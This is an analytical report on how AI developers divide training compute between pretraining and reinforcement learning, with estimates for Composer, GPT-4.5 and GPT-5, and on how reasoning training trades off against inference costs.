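For Composer 2.5, in May 2026, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the figure of 85% for "additional training and RL". The base is Kimi K2.5 again, with the remaining 15%, so Cursor added

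85 / 15 ≈ 5.7 times the compute of the base model.

Composer 2's ratio was about 3. Both models share a base, so the compute Cursor added rose by a factor of about 1.9, and the total by about 1.7. The number of computer-generated training tasks rose by a factor of 25. Cursor explains that the model began to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones. For some of these, it removed a feature from a working program, had the model rebuild it, and used the program's tests to check the result.

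The 85% is therefore an upper limit on RL's share. If continued pretraining used as much compute as Moonshot's original pretraining, at most 70% is left for RL. If it used 40% of the total, at most 45% is left for RL, and next-token prediction accounts for more than half of the model's training compute.

GPU-hours may be a better guide to FLOP for Composer than they were for R1-Zero. Cursor generates rollouts and trains on them at the same time, on separate groups of chips, so neither group has to wait for the other. Cassano calls it a myth that RL must use far more compute to generate rollouts than to train on them. He argues that, with well-optimised software, generation should need only a third as many GPUs as training, matching the 2-to-6 ratio of their FLOP. This figure is theoretical, and he does not claim that Cursor has reached it.

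Cursor also runs part of the training in 4-bit arithmetic. A 4-bit operation takes less chip time than a 16-bit one but still counts as one FLOP, so a comparison with Moonshot's pretraining could give different results in FLOP and in GPU-hours.

On CursorBench, a test Cursor builds from its engineers' own coding sessions, Composer 1 scored 38.0 and Composer 1.5, with 20 times the RL, scored 44.2. Composer 2 scored 61.3, but it had continued pretraining as well as RL, so it is unclear from the scores how much each kind of training contributed.

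Cursor's position is unusual because it did not have to pay for pretraining. A company that downloads a finished base model spends nearly all of its training budget on later stages, so its post-training share is almost bound to be high. A developer that pretrains its own models has to divide its budget between pretraining and post-training. Cursor will soon have to do the same, because it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

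### How far outsiders can check the figures

The table below lists the disclosures by date. "Good" means the developer published hours for each stage, so outsiders can recalculate the share. "Partial" means outsiders know the base model but not the amounts behind the ratio. "Poor" means the only evidence is a statement from a company or an executive.

| Model | Date | What was disclosed | Unit | By whom | Can outsiders check it? |
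|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | Post-training 0.2% of pretraining | GPU-hours | DeepSeek | Good |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 (figures Sept 2025) | Reasoning training 5.5% of V3's pretraining | GPU-hours | DeepSeek | Good |
| Industry in general | Jan 2025 | Large gains from raising RL spending from $0.1 million to $1 million | Dollars | Amodei | Poor |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | RL ten times o1's | Not stated | OpenAI | Poor |
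| Grok 4 | July 2025 | RL ten times Grok 3's and level with pretraining | Not stated | xAI | Poor |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Post-training over 10% of pretraining | Cost | DeepSeek | Partial |
| Composer 1.5 | Feb 2026 | Post-training above the base model's pretraining | Not stated | Cursor | Poor |
| Composer 2 | Mar 2026 | About 75% of compute added after the base | Not stated | Cursor, in eWeek | Partial |
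| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | 85% of compute added after the base | Not stated | Cursor | Partial |

The two entries that outsiders can check well both show small shares of compute going to post-training. Every claim that post-training has matched or passed pretraining relies on a company's own statement, and those companies had an incentive to report a high number. xAI was presenting large-scale RL as Grok 4's main advance, and Cursor gave its 75% figure when users were asking how much of Composer 2 was its own work. These incentives don't show that the numbers are false, but confirming them would require the underlying FLOP counts.

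As far as is publicly known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how they divide training compute for any of their leading models. OpenAI has given the increase from o1 to o3, but not the amount for either model. Amodei's remark was about the industry as a whole and did not include a figure for Claude. There is no comparable public information about Google's Gemini models, not even a multiple.

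OpenAI published unusually detailed data about pretraining in late 2026. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes scores for how well OpenAI's base models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a fixed sample of the company's code. These scores measure the result of pretraining, not how much compute it took. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the release but objected that it covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

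Scale AI, which prepares training data for companies including Google DeepMind and Meta, offers some indirect evidence about the large developers. In February 2026 one of its product heads said that more than half of the company's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This suggests that its customers were putting much more effort into RL. But Scale AI was counting its own projects, not its customers' compute, and a developer can run the same set of tasks for a thousand GPU-hours or a million.

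## How can a model trained with less compute be more capable?

In 2025, raising test scores took much less compute with reasoning training than with more pretraining, which is the main reason GPT-5 could beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute. On some maths and science tests, reasoning training improved early models about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so all the figures are outside estimates.

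### How big the two runs were

Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5 than about the number of FLOP. It thinks OpenAI used a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and it estimated the cluster's size partly from satellite images. The training run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

| GPT-4.5's training run | Low estimate (10th percentile) | High estimate (90th percentile) |
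|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

Multiplying the low figures gives 86 million GPU-hours and $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives 396 million GPU-hours and $1.2 billion. The three inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high, so the real cost is probably well inside that range. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is 185 million GPU-hours and about $390 million. This is consistent with Epoch AI's article on GPT-5, which says GPT-4.5 probably cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost around $500 million. At the 30–50% utilisation typical of large runs, the range of GPU-hours is equivalent to 0.9–7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

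OpenAI's naming convention gives a rough check on the GPT-4.5 estimate. In a talk about training GPT-4.5, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI staff confirmed that each whole GPT number means a 100-fold increase in compute, so half a number should mean about tenfold. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is equivalent to about three A100s, so GPT-4 took roughly 19 million H100-hours. The midpoint of the GPT-4.5 estimate is almost exactly ten times that.

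The case that GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5 is less direct. Epoch AI considers it very likely but gives no cluster size or running time for GPT-5. It argues that OpenAI had neither the time nor the training data to scale up post-training on a model as large as GPT-4.5. It also notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

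Prices also suggest that GPT-5 is smaller than GPT-4.5. At launch, GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million tokens read and $150 per million written (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5* lists $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, which is one-sixtieth of GPT-4.5's price for reading and one-fifteenth for writing. Prices also depend on profit margins and hardware, but these two factors alone are unlikely to account for gaps that large.

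Better evidence comes from a chart OpenAI published in November 2026, which shows code-prediction scores for its base models. Zvi Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except that GPT-4.5's, which came between them, scored noticeably higher, about the same as the much later GPT-5.5's. GPT-5 came out four months before GPT-5.2, so its base model was probably weaker than GPT-4.5's. Pretraining methods had improved since GPT-4.5, so a weaker score from a newer model suggests that it was pretrained with less compute.

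OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens when it released GPT-4o, and the chart's scores may not correct for that. This could distort a comparison with GPT-4, but not one between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, which both came after the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. The chart also leaves out post-training, so GPT-5's total training compute could still have exceeded GPT-4.5's if OpenAI had spent enough on RL. Epoch AI's claim therefore depends on its argument that OpenAI could not scale RL that far in time.

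### Compute-equivalent gain

To compare reasoning training with pretraining, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It calls this factor the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates pretraining compute to the score on one benchmark.
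2. Find the point where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide that by the compute of the model the reasoning model was built on.

In other words:

compute-equivalent gain = (compute at which the curve reaches o1's score) / (GPT-4o's compute)

On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, a model without reasoning training would have needed about 9 times GPT-4o's training compute to match o1. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o's training used 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so such a model would have needed 0.9–4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about as much as GPT-4.5's training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less than 20% more training compute for the reasoning models in the comparison than for the models they were built on.

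Epoch AI repeated the calculation for other pairs of models and for two sets of competition maths problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. Its central estimate for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was again about 10, but individual results ranged from 1 to 100. When allowed the most reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. The GPT models gained more on Mock AIME than on MATH, while the Claude models gained more on MATH.

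Those figures cover only tests with enough data to draw a curve. Epoch AI also compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts across all the benchmarks it tracks. The reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and improved by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They did barely better on a test of fiction writing and on GeoBench, where the model guesses where a photo was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing with o1-preview. For tasks like these, the compute-equivalent gain is close to 1.

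Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit each curve to, and some of them may have seen the test questions in training. It also had to guess which base model to compare each reasoning model with. Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. Part of the gain also comes from the longer answers that reasoning models write, not from the training.

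One source of error probably makes the estimates too low. OpenAI's pretraining methods improved from one GPT model to the next, but the curve relates all of the progress to compute alone. This overstates the effect of extra compute and so understates how much would have been needed to match o1.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and later stages draw them out. GPT-4 could already make good use of a chain of thought, he writes, and OpenAI then trained its models to do this deliberately. On this view, reasoning training can have a large effect with little compute because the model has already learned most of what it needs. Pachocki adds that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without improving its prediction score, so a model with a weaker base can still solve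 harder problems.

### The $202 million and $22 million models

Epoch AI applied a rounded gain of ten to its example budget for GPT-4.5. If the $2 million for post-training goes to reasoning training instead, the same overall performance needs only $20 million of pretraining rather than $200 million:

$200 million + $2 million = $202 million

$20 million + $2 million = $22 million

The cheaper model costs about a ninth as much. These are round numbers for illustration, and $200 million is about half the midpoint of Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4.5.

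This gives a model that equals GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better on many tasks. Epoch AI's estimate for further post-training explains how OpenAI could go beyond parity. With the new methods, it says, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Raising post-training from $2 million to $6 million would then help the cheaper model as much as raising its pretraining from $20 million to $60 million:

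| | Pretraining | Post-training | Total | Pretraining needed for the same performance without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million | $200 million |
| With reasoning training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million | $200 million |
| With three times as much of it | $20 million | $6 million | $26 million | $600 million |

The last model used an eighth as much compute as the first, but performs like a model with three times the first model's pretraining compute. OpenAI could therefore have used several times as much compute as in the bottom row and still released a better model than GPT-4.5 with less compute.

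The table applies only to tasks where the gain is about ten. If the gain is 1, as it seems to be for some kinds of writing, a model with $20 million of pretraining performs like any other model with the same pretraining budget. Epoch AI says the tenfold figure is based on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

### Why OpenAI did not give GPT-4.5 the same training

By the same reasoning, a GPT-4.5 with reasoning training should have been better than GPT-5. It would have taken only slightly more compute than GPT-4.5 did, at least for the final run.

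The experiments before that run were a bigger problem. Developers have to test which problems, graders and settings work, and every test requires generating rollouts, which takes more compute with a larger model. Before GPT-5's release, AI Futures Project guessed in *Making sense of OpenAI's models* that GPT-4.5 was about five times as big as GPT-4o. If so, each experiment would take about five times as much compute for rollouts of the same length. Methods that work on a small model may also need adjusting for a large one.

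OpenAI could instead have kept the small model and given it enough RL to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. In Epoch AI's example, that would mean raising post-training spending from $2 million to about $180 million. That much RL would have required far more problems and environments, which take time to design and collect. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as its data, time and experimental compute allowed.

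Competition left OpenAI little time to develop GPT-5. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at that model. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told the publication Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". OpenAI released GPT-5 a little over five months after GPT-4.5.

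GPT-4.5 was also expensive to run, and long reasoning would have raised the cost further. At launch prices, a 10,000-token answer cost $1.50 from GPT-4.5 and 10 cents from GPT-5. According to *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said at the time that the company was "out of GPUs", and it was unclear whether OpenAI would keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers.

Epoch AI is unsure how much running costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it by training a smaller model on its outputs. But OpenAI would still have had to post-train the large model first, so distillation would not have avoided the expensive experiments.

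xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, is a useful comparison. If xAI's claim of equal compute for RL and pretraining is right, at least one developer could do RL on that scale in mid-2025. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI had tried "to brute force their way to a result". This supports Epoch AI's view that the methods were not yet ready for runs of GPT-4.5's size, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 differ in too many other ways to settle it.

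### What GPT-4.5 still did better

The compute-equivalent gain comes mostly from maths and science questions with definite answers, which are also the easiest kind to train on. GPT-4.5's strengths were in other areas. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* tentatively credited it with verbal intelligence, detailed knowledge, sensitivity to context, and better taste and writing. In the talk that Lockwood quotes, OpenAI staff similarly said the model had more common sense and a better grasp of nuance.

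A bigger pretraining run should produce a model that knows more. A model learns facts mainly by predicting large amounts of text, and a larger model can store more of them. RL on maths problems teaches a model to use what it knows but adds little new information. Taste is harder to assess because most of the evidence is users' impressions.

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it claimed that the model also wrote better, but it published comparison samples from GPT-4o, not GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scored 90.3 on a creative-writing benchmark, ahead of o3 at 87.65, but o3 is also a reasoning model. Neither result shows whether GPT-5 matched GPT-4.5 at writing. Epoch AI found that o1 and two versions of o3-mini scored higher than GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended and creative answers. Reasoning training therefore helps with some creative tasks, even if it barely helps with fiction.

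The evidence from practical work favours GPT-5 more clearly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, which was the best published score at launch. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Epoch AI calculates that this length increased by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, compared with 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 used perhaps ten times as much as GPT-4 at most, if it used less than GPT-4.5.

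The comparison also depends on what counts as training compute. OpenAI may have used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5, which Epoch AI considers plausible for models of this kind. If so, GPT-5's total would not include the larger model's compute. Counting only the final training run also excludes the compute used for experiments, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

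### Had pretraining reached diminishing returns?

Some people drew a simpler conclusion from GPT-4.5, that scaling up pretraining no longer improved models much. Headlines in late 2024 had already reported that companies were getting too little improvement from larger runs. GPT-4.5 then used about ten times GPT-4's compute, and many people found it disappointing. *OpenAI just released GPT-5—it just didn't call it that* (Lee, 2025) presented it as a demonstration of both "the power and limits of pretrained models". If this reading is right, OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because a bigger model would not have been much better.

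The strongest version of this claim, that larger runs no longer improved the models at all, conflicts with OpenAI's data. In the talk about GPT-4.5, OpenAI staff said that loss on held-out text still fell predictably with scale. In the 2026 chart, GPT-4.5's base model also predicts code clearly better than the models released around the same time. However, both pieces of evidence come from OpenAI, and neither shows that customers would notice better prediction or pay for it.

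Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds about the same number of points to a model's scores, a pattern called log-linear. Each further point then takes more compute than the last. In Epoch AI's example, a tenfold increase in GPT-4.5's pretraining would take 100 times as much compute as a tenfold increase in its post-training. If the two increases help about equally, OpenAI should choose post-training, even though pretraining still works as well as before.

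Post-training loses its price advantage once it costs as much as pretraining. This is probably what Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, meant when he wrote, in a post quoted by Transformer, that pretraining was "just waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns". If he was right, the growth of pretraining would only pause, and OpenAI's base models did begin to improve again in 2026.

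OpenAI also lacked the chips for a much larger run. Josh You estimates that it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000, and probably more, for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. The run would have used around half of its chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments. Increasing training compute 100-fold every two years requires ten times as much computing capacity each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. A 100-fold increase every three years would still require nearly five times as much each year.

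GPT-4.5 may also have been a poor test of the value of a large base model, because OpenAI released it without reasoning training. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow cites results from open models in which RL worked much better on models with more pretraining. He also quotes Amodei as saying that developers originally scaled models up because smaller ones "weren't smart enough" for RL from human feedback. If the same holds for reasoning training, part of the benefit of GPT-4.5's pretraining would have appeared only after a large RL stage. OpenAI has not announced a reasoning model built on GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot measure that benefit.

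## How much of the gain comes from training, and how much from longer reasoning in use?

The best public evidence, from a single pair of Claude models, suggests that most of the early improvement on maths and science tests came from longer answers. The two causes are hard to separate, because the model needed reasoning training before it could make good use of the extra length. A developer pays for training once, but for long answers every time someone uses the model.

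### Separating the two effects

Reasoning training improves a model's answers at the same length and also lets the model benefit from writing much longer ones. The compute-equivalent gain of about tenfold includes both effects.

In October 2025, Toby Ord used Epoch AI's benchmark results to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning in the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores at several reasoning settings against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote, and the points lay close to a straight line. He extended the line back to the length of Claude 3.5's answers to estimate what Claude 3.7 would score at that length. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score is the effect of training, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

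| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers were about 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's. According to Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the first reasoning models cost only about 1% more to train than their base models. Nearly all of the added cost therefore came from using the models.

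Epoch AI had found a roughly even split with the same two models. It switched off Claude 3.7's extended thinking and credited the remaining improvement over Claude 3.5 to training. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5, so Epoch AI's method counts some of the effect of length as training. Ord's method corrects for that. The two splits are also in different units, percentage points for Ord and equivalent pretraining compute for Epoch AI.

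Ord's percentages are a better guide to where the cost falls than to which cause of the gain matters more. Making Claude 3.5's answers 30 times as long without reasoning training would probably have helped little. Training added afterwards would then have been credited with nearly all of the 34-point gain on MATH.

If Claude 3.7 differs from Claude 3.5 in more than its reasoning training, the effect of that training at a fixed length is even smaller than Ord estimated.

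### What a tenfold increase buys

Ord next compared the returns to more RL with the returns to longer reasoning. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME maths competition, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Each chart covers roughly a 100-fold increase in compute.

| | Score at the low end | Score with 100 times the compute | Points per tenfold increase |
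|---|---|---|---|
| Inference compute | about 20% | about 80% | 30 |
| RL compute | about 33% | about 66% | 16–17 |

Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase. If the two effects simply add up, then over the range of the charts

score ≈ constant + 15 × log₁₀(RL compute) + 30 × log₁₀(inference compute)

Multiplying RL compute by 10 adds 15 points, about the same gain as multiplying inference compute by 3 (10^(15/30) ≈ 3). Raising the score from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the inference compute or 10,000 times the RL compute.

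Later models fit this pattern. On OpenAI's chart of o1 and o3 during RL, the score rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase. On OpenAI's charts of score against tokens used, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 for the same score, as the rule predicts for a model with a tenth of the RL compute. o3 in turn needed about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond.

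The exchange rate applies only to scores that the older model can reach. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, a February 2026 reply to Ord, agrees that more inference is often the cheaper option for tasks within the older model's reach. But it points out that RL also lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference.

### How much weight the charts can bear

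Epoch AI also objects in its reply that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts. This is a minor problem, because Ord's paper, from November 2025, includes a version with relative numbers, which confirms the 100-fold range. Small errors in reading the slope are a bigger problem, because they lead to large errors in the result. At 15 points per tenfold increase, a 60-point gain takes 10,000 times the RL compute. At 15.5 points it takes about 7,400 times, and at 16.5 points, the slope implied by Ord's own reading of the o1 chart, about 4,300 times. "Several thousand times" would be a safer summary than "10,000 times".

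The RL slope also depends on how the developer does RL. OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while it was a small part of the total, and Epoch AI thinks that better algorithms and better training problems have probably raised the returns since. If the RL slope doubled and the inference slope stayed the same, ten times the RL compute would improve performance as much as ten times the inference compute, closing the gap Ord describes.

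Part of the gap may arise because answers get longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. That alone would halve the slope, even if each tenfold increase in steps helped as much as before.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 adds little support for the rule. OpenAI disclosed the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 but has not published a figure for GPT-5. Ord suggests another tenfold increase because it would fit the threefold reduction in tokens, so that reduction cannot also confirm the rule. The reduction may instead come from a different base model or more training in being concise. Anthropic, for example, made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

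Ord's boldest estimate is that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to match the gain from one whole-numbered GPT generation. He bases this on two earlier studies, one of them about board games, which suggest that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. To convert from inference to RL, he then doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, which turns 1,000 into 1,000,000.

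The first step has some support. By that rule, answers 30 times as long are worth about 30^(2/3), or roughly ten, times the pretraining compute, which is close to Epoch AI's compute-equivalent gain. The second step extends a slope measured over a 10,000-fold range to a million-fold range and assumes that the methods will not improve.

Ord concluded in November 2025 that RL could improve reasoning cheaply for perhaps one or two more tenfold increases in compute, after which only inference would be left to scale. He was right that RL stops being cheap once it costs as much as pretraining. But pretraining could still bring gains. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data on its base models as showing that they began improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

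The evidence also comes from a narrow set of tests. AIME, MATH, GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 all have definite answers. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles, and Ord found a similar inference slope on it. Since reasoning models arrived, Epoch AI has found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and maths. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that gives models five attempts and no outside tools.

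Ord's account would predict this, because a model has little chance to use extra compute under those limits. Epoch AI instead suggests that developers have not aimed their RL at such tasks. It also has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

### From a one-time bill to a bill per query

Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reasoning training. The base model writes 500 tokens per answer and the reasoning model writes 15,000, or 30 times as many. At $10 per million tokens, GPT-5's launch price, an answer goes from half a cent to 15 cents. (The developer's own cost would be lower than the list price.)

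With n queries over the model's lifetime, the added cost per query is

$1,000,000 / n + $0.145

The cost of reasoning training per query shrinks as more people use the model, but the extra cost of longer answers per query does not. At a million queries a day, longer answers add $145,000 a day. In total, this extra spending exceeds the cost of reasoning training within a week and reaches $53 million in a year.

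By Ord's rule, the developer can get a further improvement by either increasing RL tenfold or tripling the length of the answers. Tripling them from 15,000 tokens to 45,000 adds 30 cents per query. The table shows how many queries the model has to answer before the extra RL becomes cheaper.

| RL spending | Extra training cost | Queries to break even | Time at a million queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
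| $1 million to $10 million | $9 million | 30 million | 1 month |
| $10 million to $100 million | $90 million | 300 million | 10 months |
| $100 million to $1 billion | $900 million | 3 billion | 8 years |

The first increase is an easy decision, and Ord calls increases of this kind a great deal for a company with many users. The third pays off only if the model answers far more long queries or stays in use far longer. A company with 100 million such queries a day would recover even the $900 million in a month, so the limit on RL spending depends partly on how much people use the model.

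Some people's use of models is already expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of its models a day in October, at list prices, and that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Those sums cover many tasks, including coding agents that run for hours, and OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models.

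### Does the inference cost last?

Epoch AI accepts that long reasoning is expensive at first but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of capability soon falls. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold over the eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

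Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of doing a given task with AI generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. In its example, a task costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it. At the faster rate, the same task costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At the slower rate, it still costs $2,000 after two years. The 15-cent answer in the example above would cost between 1.5 and 3 cents after one year.

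*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives the same range for price falls, a factor of 5 to 10 a year, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software engineering. It uses price data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, so it is not a fully independent check. An earlier Epoch AI study found much faster falls, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and score. Epoch AI now considers that study less suitable evidence because the study does not account for the longer answers of reasoning models.

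The savings come from cheaper chips, more efficient software, smaller models and shorter reasoning. Developers often make the smaller models by distillation, which may exaggerate the trend, because distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. Epoch AI acknowledges this and expects a limit to how small a capable model can be.

Even if the price of today's capability keeps falling, that doesn't lower the bill of someone who always wants the newest model. A tenfold price drop over a year is a fall of about 17% a month, while the median OpenAI researcher's usage, valued at list prices, rose 62% between September and October 2026. Those researchers were presumably giving the models more or harder work as the models improved.

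Higher spending on inference may be no problem if the work is worth more. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes comparing the cost of inference with the cost of hiring a person for the same task. If a model spends $10 on a task that a person would charge $1,000 to do, and its successor spends $100 on a $10,000 task, the cost of inference has risen tenfold but is still 1% of the human cost. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind. The paper's charts use invented data, so they illustrate the idea but don't test it.

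*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared the fewest tokens any model needed for each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a skilled person would take. It describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens grow with human time raised to that power, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, which supports Redwood Research's view.

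AISI's own examples, however, suggest a steeper rise. A task that takes a person a minute uses thousands of tokens, one that takes an hour uses millions, and one that takes a week uses billions. Between the first two, token use grows roughly a thousandfold, while the time a person needs grows only 60-fold. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, it is unclear whether longer tasks use more tokens per hour of human work.

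### Spending more than the model saw in training

Ord and Epoch AI mostly treat inference compute as a single quantity. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes inference within the range a model used during training from inference beyond it. Suppose a developer trains a model on attempts of up to 100,000 tokens. The model may stop improving at that length, or keep improving at a million tokens or more. Tillman calls the second case "compute extrapolation".

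His definition leaves out rare, very expensive training tasks, because a model learns little from a handful of them. He sets a level N so that tasks using more than N FLOP each account for at most 1% of the total training compute. The "ceiling" is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The "slope" measures how much of the earlier trend survives beyond N. If a model scores 50% at N, the earlier trend predicts 65% at 10N, and the model really scores 59%, the slope is

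(59 − 50) / (65 − 50) = 0.6

Tillman thinks that o1 and R1 had little or no compute extrapolation, and that developers began to master it only in the year before his essay, perhaps just in some fields. He expects it to work best in maths and cybersecurity, where a model can easily check whether it is making progress.

If he is right, a developer can train a model on fairly short tasks and still sell it for much longer ones. RL would then be cheaper than Ord's account suggests, because training would not need attempts as long as the model's hardest work. Each use could become even more expensive.

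Outsiders can rarely test this because they don't know N. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks, with caps of 5–30 million tokens per attempt. They also drew on earlier cybersecurity tests with caps of 50 and 100 million. Scores on some benchmarks kept rising far beyond the usual budgets, and newer models usually scored higher with large budgets.

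These results do not establish compute extrapolation, because Anthropic and OpenAI may have trained the models on very long tasks. The researchers' software also replaced earlier parts of a long attempt with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, so a run of 10 million tokens was not one continuous chain of thought. In one version of the tests, the software reported whether each submission was correct and let the model try again, which is feedback that a user with an unsolved problem usually can't provide.

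Tillman also expects improvements from running many agents together, but the evidence is less encouraging. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents help to finish many problems quickly but soon stop helping with harder ones, though he notes that there are few experiments on this. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget across separate attempts worked best on question-and-answer tests and worst on tasks where the model works in a persistent environment, such as a software project.

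### What a training figure means when the score depends on the budget

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but its score can still change a lot with the inference budget. AISI estimated the length of cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For one recent model, the estimate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. Someone comparing several models' scores with their training compute could therefore rank that model quite differently depending on which result they used.

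AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so even when two models get the same budget, the gap between them can widen as that budget grows. For models released over the previous year, its estimate of progress on cybersecurity tasks was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, so one score is a reasonable summary there.

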